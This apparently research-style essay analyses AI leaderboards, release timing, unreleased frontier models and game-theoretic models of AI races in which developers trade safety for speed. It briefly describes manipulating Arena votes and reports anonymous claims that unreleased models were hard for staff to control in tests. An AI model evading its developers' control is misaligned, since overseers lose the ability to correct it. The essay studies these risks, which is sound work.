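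Only the operators can remove votes, so anyone else who wanted to manipulate the ranking would have to add them. According to Huang and colleagues, an experiment by Min and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few hundred manipulated votes in a record of 1.7 million could significantly change the top places. Hiding the models' names only partly protects against this, because other researchers have shown that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer. In September 2025, Arena began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. That should catch a single careless attacker, but would be less effective against someone who spread the same votes over many accounts.

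## What the timing of model releases shows and hides

Model launches are a second scoreboard beside the leaderboards. A launch has a date and a version number, and the developer usually publishes benchmark scores that compare the new model with its rivals. A new model may join a leaderboard the same day or weeks later. According to Arena's changelog, Google's Gemini 3 Pro joined the text ranking on 18 November 2025, the day of its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, but it did not join the text ranking until 31 July.

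A release shows how capable a developer's models are on a day the developer picks. Until the next release, outsiders see an old score while the developer keeps working, and some models are never released.

### How long first place lasts

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. None of the 17 later leaders lasted 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks. The table lists the leaders since December 2024, with scores from a later version of Epoch AI's data.

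| First place from | Model | Index score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 98 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.6 | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | 23 |
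| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | at least 54 |

Eleven models took first place between January 2025 and June 2026, but the leading company changed only five times, because OpenAI's new models mostly replaced its own earlier ones. OpenAI was first on 479 (91 percent) of the 524 days before Claude Fable 5 came out. None of the eleven launches changed which country led. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. So a lead lasts weeks for a model, often months for a company and years for a country.

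Epoch counts any gain, however small, as a change of leader. In all eleven cases the margins of error of the new and old leaders overlapped, and Epoch notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The exact order of neighbouring models is therefore uncertain, but the overall climb is clear, since the top score rose by about 20 points in 18 months.

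First place can change without a new release, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. One version of Epoch's data shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, while the version in the table shows Claude Fable 5 ahead by 162.5 to 161.7.

Different scoreboards can also have different leaders at the same time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as first on Arena in March 2026 and OpenAI's best model as fourth. On Epoch's index, OpenAI led throughout that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 was never first. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored about one point higher.

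Developers release models at very different rates. The next table counts only models released from January 2025 to 2 August 2026 that beat all of their developer's earlier models on Epoch's index. The two Llama 4 models, which Meta released a day apart, count as one.

| Developer | New best models | Median interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 57 days | 120 days |
| Anthropic | 9 | 70 days | 125 days |
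| Google | 5 | 72 days | 166 days |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 111 days | 144 days |
| Meta | 3 | 257 days | 367 days |

These intervals leave out the smaller and cheaper models that developers release in between. If those are included, releases came much faster in the autumn of 2026. In September, Arena added nine new language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to its boards.

### Two developers four months apart

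Suppose developers A and B improve at the same steady rate, with B always 4 months behind. A releases models at months 0, 6 and 12, and B at months 5 and 11. Each release is the developer's best model at the time. The table gives each model's ability in months of progress, with A's first model at zero. B's month 5 model scores 1 because it matches the level A had reached in month 1.

| Month | Who releases | Score of the new model | Public standing afterwards |
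|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | A ahead |
| 5 | B | 1 | B ahead by 1 |
| 6 | A | 6 | A ahead by 5 |
| 11 | B | 7 | B ahead by 1 |
| 12 | A | 12 | A ahead by 5 |

First place changes hands four times in a year, and each change could produce a headline about a lost lead, although B has been 4 months behind all along. The public gap never equals the true gap at any given moment, but it does on average. In every six months, A is ahead by 5 months for five months and B is ahead by 1 month for one month, so the average gap is (5 × 5 − 1 × 1) / 6 = 4 months. This depends on the two releasing equally often. If B released only once a year, its public model would usually be older, and the average public gap would be 7 months.

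B takes first place only when it launches more than 4 months after A's latest model. If A released a model every 3 months, B would never lead. Frequent launches can therefore keep a company with a modest lead in first place almost permanently. This may partly explain why OpenAI, which had the shortest typical interval between launches of the five companies, was first for so long.

Timing also affects estimates of how far behind a follower is. One common method counts the months until the follower matches a given release by the leader. If B releases every six months, the result could be anywhere from 4 to almost 10 months, depending on B's launch dates, and would average 7. By a similar method, Epoch AI put Chinese models 7 months behind American ones on average, with a range from 4 to 14. Some of that spread could come from release dates, though probably less than in the example, since several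 Chinese companies launch at different times and a match by any of them counts.

An outsider can partly correct for timing by drawing a straight line between a developer's successive releases. In the example, a line from A's first model to its second puts A at 5 in month 5, which is 4 above B's new model. This matches the true gap, but an outsider can calculate it only after A releases its second model.

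The same method suggests that OpenAI and Google were about level when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, late in OpenAI's release cycle. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index by 2.8 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro took it back 23 days later by 2.0. A straight line between the scores of OpenAI's leading models of October and December puts OpenAI at 153.4 on Gemini 3 Pro's release day, when that model scored 153.1. This estimate assumes that OpenAI improved steadily between its two launches, which nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI may also have hurried its launch in response to Google's.

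Google's earlier spell in first place has a similar explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 22 days in the spring of 2025, until OpenAI released o3. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI first announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. The released version may have differed from the announced one, but OpenAI had already shown a successor to o1 when Google's model overtook o1.

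Meta's year between flagship models had a larger effect. Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind the leader on Epoch's index when Meta released it in April 2025. A year later, Meta had not released a better model, and the gap had grown to more than 25 points. Then Meta released Muse Spark, and the gap fell to 6 points in a day. Stanford HAI's report, whose Arena data stop just before that release, linked Meta's flat score to a slowdown in releases and noted that newer models might be on the way. That caution was sensible, because a company's score can stay flat while its unreleased models improve.

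News reports tend to treat such changes as reversals of fortune. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) described leaders who are "crowned — and dethroned — every few months", with power passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic. The article was also about revenue, customers and investors' opinions, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses. But a reader could easily conclude that the technical lead had also changed every few months, when OpenAI had been first on Epoch's index for all but 23 days of the preceding year.

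The age of a company's latest model and the size of the new gap help show whether the company has really lost its lead. Epoch found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. The margins of error for the leaders of 2026 are about 3 points each way, so the index can't reliably detect a one-month lead, the most B ever has in the example.

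### Models that outsiders cannot test

The example assumes that each developer releases its best model, but in 2026 the leading American companies often did not. In April Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at hacking, so it gave the model only to selected organizations to help them secure their software. An Epoch AI review in June found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Epoch's data include an entry for an early version of the model, but no overall score for it.

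In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards, for general use. With that release, Anthropic took first place on Epoch's index. If Mythos Preview was about as capable overall, Anthropic had already been ahead for up to two months, and the date it took first place reflects when it was ready to sell such a model.

A company can also choose never to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that appeared to be stronger than the Mythos line and that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for programming and generating data. It was one of many exploratory versions that Anthropic trains as part of its research, and its improvement over Mythos was smaller than the earlier improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic also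 said that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities, so even the company could not measure the model's abilities precisely.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out late for safety reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies' launch dates therefore depended partly on how each judged risk.

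The delay was visible on Arena's board for building websites. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first in the last week of August. A week later, GPT-6 Astra entered 109 points above it, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings. A lead of that size means winning about 65 percent of votes between the two. Anyone who used the August board to compare the companies was comparing Anthropic's public work with an old OpenAI model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would at first limit the new model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, so a public test of hacking could miss abilities that the model has.

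Unreleased models also produced the major mathematical results of the autumn. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. These results show that the companies have systems with remarkable abilities, but they can't replace a score, because a proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the company used or how the model would do at anything else.

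Mills reported in November that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that staff had struggled to control in tests, and many employees doubted that anyone could release them safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling access to particular products built on them. The sources are anonymous. The mathematical results make the general claim credible, but neither those results nor the phrase "far more powerful" establishes how large the gap is. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

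### How secrecy changes the ranking

A public ranking orders developers by what they have decided to release as well as by what they can build. In the simple case of two developers who improve at the same steady rate, the average public gap is:

public gap = L + (T_B − T_A)/2 + (h_B − h_A)

Suppose developer B is 4 months behind developer A, and both release a model every 6 months. If A holds each finished model for 6 months before releasing it and B releases at once, B appears to be 2 months ahead on average, because the public gap is B's true lag minus A's holding time (4 − 6 = −2).

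Developers who hold back more therefore look weaker than they are, and those who publish quickly look closer to the front. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay puts a developer 7 points lower on Epoch's index. At the beginning of August 2026, only about 5 points separated Claude Fable 5 from Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, made by Moonshot. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the public gap between the countries is smaller than the real one. But outsiders don't know what either country's companies keep to themselves, so they can only guess whether the public gap is too small or too large.

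Rankings of open-weight models clearly show the influence of release policy. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compared the best open-weight models from each region on Arena. China's best passed America's in December 2024 and extended its lead through January 2026. In the same period, every leader on Epoch's index, which includes models with private parameters, was American. Both findings can be right because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameters of their best models, so a ranking of open-weight models compares China's strongest models with America's second tier.

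Secrecy can also improve a developer's image. A company that releases a model only when it would take first place seems to win every time it competes. One that publishes its model's best proofs but not its failures may seem further ahead than it is to someone who looks only at its announcements. Someone who looks only at rankings, however, will tend to underestimate a secretive company.

The models that companies hold back may also matter most. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the models a company's own researchers use could affect its future position more than the ones it sells. Anthropic was using Model 2 for this kind of work in August, when no public leaderboard included it.

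### Short sprints without a fresh start

Huntington pictured a race in quality as a series of short dashes. AI launches fit this picture in one respect, which is that new models quickly take away the value of old ones. GPT-6 Astra entered Arena's website board in first place at the start of September 2026. By mid-November it was fifth, behind three models from Anthropic and one from Google, IT之家 reported. Having several models that once ranked first does not help a company regain first place, just as Britain's sailing ships did not help it compete with steamships.

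The comparison fails because developers do not start each dash afresh. A model launch resets the public ranking, but the developers keep their chips, staff, data and unreleased models. In the example, B begins every dash 4 months behind. The dashes also have no common start or finish, since each developer decides when to reveal its progress, and they last about seven weeks, compared with several years for the naval ones.

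Public rankings are also a poor guide to the moments that worried Huntington, when one competitor is about to overtake another. First place often changes with little consequence, while one company's unreleased model could overtake another's without affecting any public ranking.

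## Whether competitors who can see their rank compete harder

A public ranking might make a runner-up speed up if the leader is just ahead, or give up if the leader is far ahead. "Competing harder" can mean doing more work or taking fewer precautions to go faster. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied how hard people work in contests, while theorists of AI races have mostly studied precautions, using mathematical models in which a small change in assumptions can reverse the effect of visibility.

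### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

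A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety, but taking risks matters more than skill when µ is small.

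Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the n teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses total safety.

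If every team knows every capability, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the runner-up has no reason to challenge the leader at that level of safety. The smaller the gap, the fewer precautions the leader can take without being challenged, and with a tiny gap it can take almost none.

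Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 1.5. With no information, both choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the average risk is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them, which averages 0.5. Safety is capped at 1, though, which lowers its average to 0.48 and raises the risk to 52 percent. The table gives the risk of disaster for this case and four others, calculated from the same formulas.

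| Teams | µ | Enmity e | No information | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Learning about their own capabilities increases the danger in every row, but learning about each other's, which is what a ranking provides, increases it only where enmity is at its maximum. In the two rows with moderate enmity, a public ranking makes the race safer, an exception they note.

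Secrecy between AI developers would not bring back the safest case, in which no team knows even its own capabilities, because each developer can still test its own models. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers may still not know how far they are from some final goal, but they are no longer ignorant of what their current models can do. The realistic choice is between developers knowing only their own capabilities and knowing their rivals' as well.

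Those columns differ because the danger comes from different situations. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that two teams are both weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, which is why public information doubles the risk when µ is 3 and enmity is 1.

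### When a small lead does not decide the race

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. In their version the probability that a state wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here d is the state's score minus its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. The curve has the same shape as the one that converts Arena scores into vote shares. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, so luck almost entirely decides the race. Its chance rises to 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50.

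Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the older model that the race is safest when states don't know even their own capability. They also find that risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting safety is pointless if it hardly improves the chance of winning. But they find that seeing a rival's capability isn't always dangerous. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information makes the race riskier than private information does when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6.

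States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover a narrow gap cut safety to win. The incentive to cut safety weakens quickly as decisiveness falls, because a tiny difference in score no longer decides everything. States that don't know where their rival stands adjust more slowly. In the plotted case, the disadvantage of visibility also disappears at the other extreme, when m is infinite and the older model's formulas apply. The risk is then about 49 percent with or without visibility.

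Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, since competitors then know how resources turn into progress. This fits AI companies that use similar methods to improve each generation of models. But a seven-week lead rarely determines the final outcome. Decisiveness would be high only if reaching some threshold first, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, gave a company a permanent advantage.

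A wide gap can make a race riskier. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states use a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a larger gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high. A ranking that showed a large lead could therefore reassure less hostile competitors but alarm bitter ones.

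### When effort peaks and when a follower gives up

Economists have long studied races with visible positions, usually between two firms seeking a patent. Their models have no disasters, so competing "harder" means only spending more on research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that a small visible lead can end a race at once. If the leader can match every step the follower takes, the follower can't catch up and has no reason to spend anything, so the leader can slow down. Competition continues if the follower can jump ahead, for example because the leader notices its progress late.

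In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers modeled a race in which progress depends partly on luck, so the follower stays in the race. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

A lead of one step can discourage the follower and let the leader relax. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each firm's chance of making the next discovery equals its share of their combined spending. If each needs one more discovery to win, both spend 25 in equilibrium. If firm A needs one and firm B needs two, A wins the prize by making the next discovery, and otherwise the firms are level. Being level is worth 25 to each, because each would have an even chance of winning 100 and would spend 25. A therefore has 75 at stake in the next discovery and B has 25. A spends about 14 and B about 5, for a total of 19 instead of the 50 they would spend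 if level.

States may be harder to discourage than firms. A firm that abandons a patent race loses what it has spent, but a state that falls behind in military technology can lose security it already had. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defence program of the 1980s. If it had succeeded, it might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear weapons and put the United States in a dominant position. In the example of the two firms, this is like adding a penalty for losing. A penalty of 100 would make both firms spend twice as much, although A would still spend three times as much as B.

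Wanting rank for its own sake can also keep a competitor that is behind in the race. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* defines a "prestige race" as one in which states compete for standing as well as for security, and uses the Space Race as its main case. Prestige depends on what others can see, so hiding a public ranking would remove some of the reason to compete in such a race.

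### Contests with and without a public leaderboard

The best evidence on visible rank comes from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 large Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. All 57 displayed a leaderboard, so they could not be compared directly with contests that had none. Lemus and Marshall built a model of how a player decides whether to submit another entry or quit, fitted it to the contest records, and simulated the same contests with rivals' scores hidden.

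Contests had about 21 percent more entries with a leaderboard, and the best score was 1.7 percent higher. Most of the extra entries came from stronger players, who stayed in the contest longer. Weaker players tended to quit earlier, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. In about one contest in five, the leaderboard made the best score worse.

Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment with 220 students, divided into 44 contests of five players. Each contest lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard, and these received an average of 31.6 more entries than the rest. Since the average over all 44 was 23.6, this means about 39 entries with a leaderboard and 8 without. The best scores were also higher in contests with a leaderboard, by 0.057 on an average of 0.192.

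The two results differ so much because players without a leaderboard received different information in each study. In the simulations they could still see their own scores, but in the experiment they received no feedback. The students with a leaderboard learned both whether their methods worked and where they ranked, and either could have encouraged them to continue. The 21 percent from the simulations is therefore a better estimate of the effect of seeing how rivals are doing, although it depends on the model's assumptions about how players decide.

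The leaderboard increased participation more where an entry was expensive relative to the prize and where the scores of strong players varied more. When scores vary more, the lead changes more often, so falling behind is less discouraging. Both conditions seem to fit AI, where models are expensive and leads are short. But these conditions explained only about 17 percent of the differences between Kaggle contests, so they are a weak basis for predicting how companies behave.

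Other studies of programmers also find that the effect depends on skill. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* used records of 2,775 people in 755 software contests that assigned players at random. Most performed worse when they faced more competitors, while the most skilled performed better. In *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025) examined more than 4.6 million encounters among 16,846 programmers. They found that the effect of rivalry depends on a person's skill and on the risk of losing status, and that rivalry can do harm, whereas earlier research had found that people perform better against their rivals.

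The companies near the top of an AI ranking are more like Kaggle's strong players than its weak ones. A ranking might therefore speed up progress at the frontier by making these companies work harder, while reducing the number of competitors by prompting weaker ones to leave.

### Rivalry near first place

Rank also affects how people treat close rivals, even when they aren't choosing how hard to work. *Ranks and rivals* (Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez, 2006) reported eight studies of willingness to cooperate with a rival. People were less willing to choose the option with the greatest joint gain when they and the rival were near the top, for example second and third, than when they were 202nd and 203rd. The same happened near the bottom and near a meaningful threshold in the middle. Program on Negotiation's *Eyeing the Competition* gives the example of the Fortune 500, a list of large American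 companies. The 500th company competes more with the 501st, which is not on the list, than the 103rd does with its neighbour.

In *Rankings, standards, and competition*, Garcia and Tor found that people near the top of a ranking became more competitive when a rival was about to pass them in it, but not when the rival was only about to do better on a particular task.

*Preferences for rank in competition* points out that these studies asked people to make choices with imaginary profits or grades. Its own research also found that people particularly want to be first and to avoid being last, but it too used a hypothetical competition. The finding about rank is consistent across the studies, but they show what people say they would do when nothing is at stake. A company's managers also answer to investors and customers, who might restrain a wasteful rivalry or encourage it.

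### An AI race in the laboratory

In the contests described so far, trying harder could not cause an accident. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added that risk in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They put about 340 people in pairs, and each player chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step. Unsafe moved a player forward by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but each Unsafe choice increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

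The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that each person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and people chose Unsafe often at every level of risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

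The effect of position was less certain than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in an analysis that left out players' first choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

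These patterns agree with the idea that a visible gap calms a leader and alarms a follower, but the researchers found them after their predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The strong response to a rival's last move suggests that seeing a rival act carelessly may matter more to competitors than seeing their rank. A leaderboard shows capability but not how many precautions a developer took, so a competitor who falls behind has to guess whether the leader was more skilful or less careful.

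All the pairs competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without seeing each other's progress. No study described here has tested that directly.

### The case against secrecy

Competitors who can't see each other's progress still guess at it, and they may assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb. The American program pressed ahead partly because its leaders did not know how far along Germany was. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Here, an accurate public ranking might have removed a main reason for the race.

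In the private-information model, a weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength takes large risks, because it can win only if the rival is weak too. If it could see that the rival was far ahead, it would have no reason to take those risks. A strong team that can't see its rivals has to allow for one of them being just behind. A team that can see it has a wide lead can use that lead to make its work safer.

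Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, which they sort by the size of the gap and by whether the laggard could see it.

| What the laggard knew | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's capability hidden | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the race for long-range missiles in the 1950s |
| Rival's capability public | High risk: the Space Race | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

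The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production in the 1950s, apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. It couldn't show the missiles, and the United States, believing itself behind, quickly built its own. By contrast, most states that could have built nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could see that the nuclear powers were far ahead, and they gained access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the race.

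The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks. By 1961 the United States had learned that it led the Soviet Union by 40 missiles to 4, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965. A mistaken fear can explain why the build-up began, but most of the build-up came after the mistake was known. The treaty case also has other explanations, including the threat of international punishment. The Space Race supports the opposite view. A public Soviet success in October 1957 led the United States to speed up a satellite project it had neglected, and it launched its first satellite less than four months later.

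Models of war give more support to openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in formal models of races to accumulate existing weapons, which Huntington called quantitative races, better information about a rival's strength usually reduces the danger. Each side can better predict how a war would end and has less reason to fight over a mistaken estimate. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2011) models how states might go to war because they expect a new military technology to shift the balance of power. In a later model, Bas and Coe found that a strong state's estimate of how soon a rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the program does. A state that underestimates how long the rival needs might attack when the weapon is still years from completion.

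Rivals may also need to see the gap to make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. States that can't agree on the size of the gap would struggle to tell whether such a deal is possible or how much the leader should share.

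This argument is convincing when the gap is wide and both sides can verify it. It is much weaker when competitors are close, because they then learn from a trusted ranking that either could win. Secrecy can also prevent a race from starting. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and its rivals did not respond to a program whose progress they couldn't see. A public demonstration shows that something is possible as well as who did it first, so it can draw in competitors who had doubted it could be done.

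### From these settings to AI companies

Most of the formal models have two competitors, but several companies and at least two states compete in AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with maximum enmity and µ at 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 30 to 54 percent when information is public. The best of five teams is more likely to have a close rival than the better of two. The risk rises even more when information is private, from 15 to 50 percent, so in this example adding competitors makes the race more dangerous but reduces the effect of visibility.

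The winner of an AI race may not take everything, either. A company whose model ranks third can still earn a large income, and users everywhere may benefit from a rival's success. In the two-firm example, splitting the prize 75 to 25 would halve both firms' spending, because the winner would get only 50 more than the loser. In the AI model, sharing the prize has much the same effect as lowering enmity. With two teams and µ at 1.5, halving enmity lowers the risk under public information from 52 to 30 percent, slightly below the risk under private information. A windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits, relies on the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the public-information version of the same model. If states treat AI as a contest for military dominance, however, a company sharing its income would do little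 to lower the enmity between those states.

AI rankings also differ from the public information in these models, where everyone knows each team's true capability. A leaderboard shows an old and noisy measurement of the AI systems that developers have chosen to release. If it makes a wide gap look narrow, it can make the race as dangerous as a close one. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a true gap of 0.6. A leader who knows the gap chooses a safety level of 0.6. If both teams believe a ranking that puts the gap at 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 percent although neither team has become more capable.

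Kaggle's leaderboards are much less noisy. A player's public and final scores come from different parts of the test data, and they correlate at 0.99. Even so, the eventual winner was among the top three on the public leaderboard in only about 79 percent of contests. The top AI models are often separated by less than the margin of error, and a follower can take first place for a few weeks just by launching later than the leader.

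A well-informed company would give little weight to a small change in rank, because it has its own tests, knows about its own unreleased models and can estimate how soon the leader will launch another. In the formal models, rivals respond to the size of the gap, so a one-point lead should affect them no more than a tie. The studies of rank suggest that people respond to rank itself, most strongly near the top. If managers, investors and officials react in the same way, a swap between first and second place could intensify competition even when it reflects only noise in the scores.

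## How AI companies respond to rankings and rival launches

AI company managers pay attention to their companies' places in public rankings. It is harder to show that the rankings themselves change what managers do, because a rival's new model usually also threatens to take customers and revenue.

### What depends on a rank

Leaderboard rankings reach people who never visit the leaderboards. In April 2026, the bank MUFG included *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) in its weekly note on AI. The list gave the models' names and Arena ranks, with two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, but not their scores.

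Companies also advertise with rankings. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it pointed to the model's lead on several of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 After 'Code Red' Push To Counter Google's Gemini 3*. Elon Musk had earlier promoted Grok 4, from his company xAI, as the smartest AI in the world, but Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends* reported that it had tied for third on Arena's leaderboard, behind models from Google and OpenAI.

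On Polymarket, a prediction market, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month, and Polymarket has used Arena's text ranking to settle these bets. A contract pays $1 if the chosen company comes first, so its price in cents is roughly the percent chance that traders give that company. Around the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI's contract cost about 48 cents and Google's 45, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Grok 4 then entered the leaderboard in third place.

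These bets give outsiders a reason to manipulate Arena's votes, and people who know a company's launch dates could profit by betting. Huang and colleagues found that two votes decided first place in an old set of Arena data, which is more worrying if someone can earn money from the result.

It is hard to connect a company's share price to its leaderboard rank, because investors also learn about its prices, products and costs from the launch that changes the ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2025, and Google and Meta earned most of their revenue from advertising.

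### Arena's own business

Arena began as a university project and is now a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025, at a reported valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million in January 2026, at $1.7 billion. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the borrowers they rate pay their fees.

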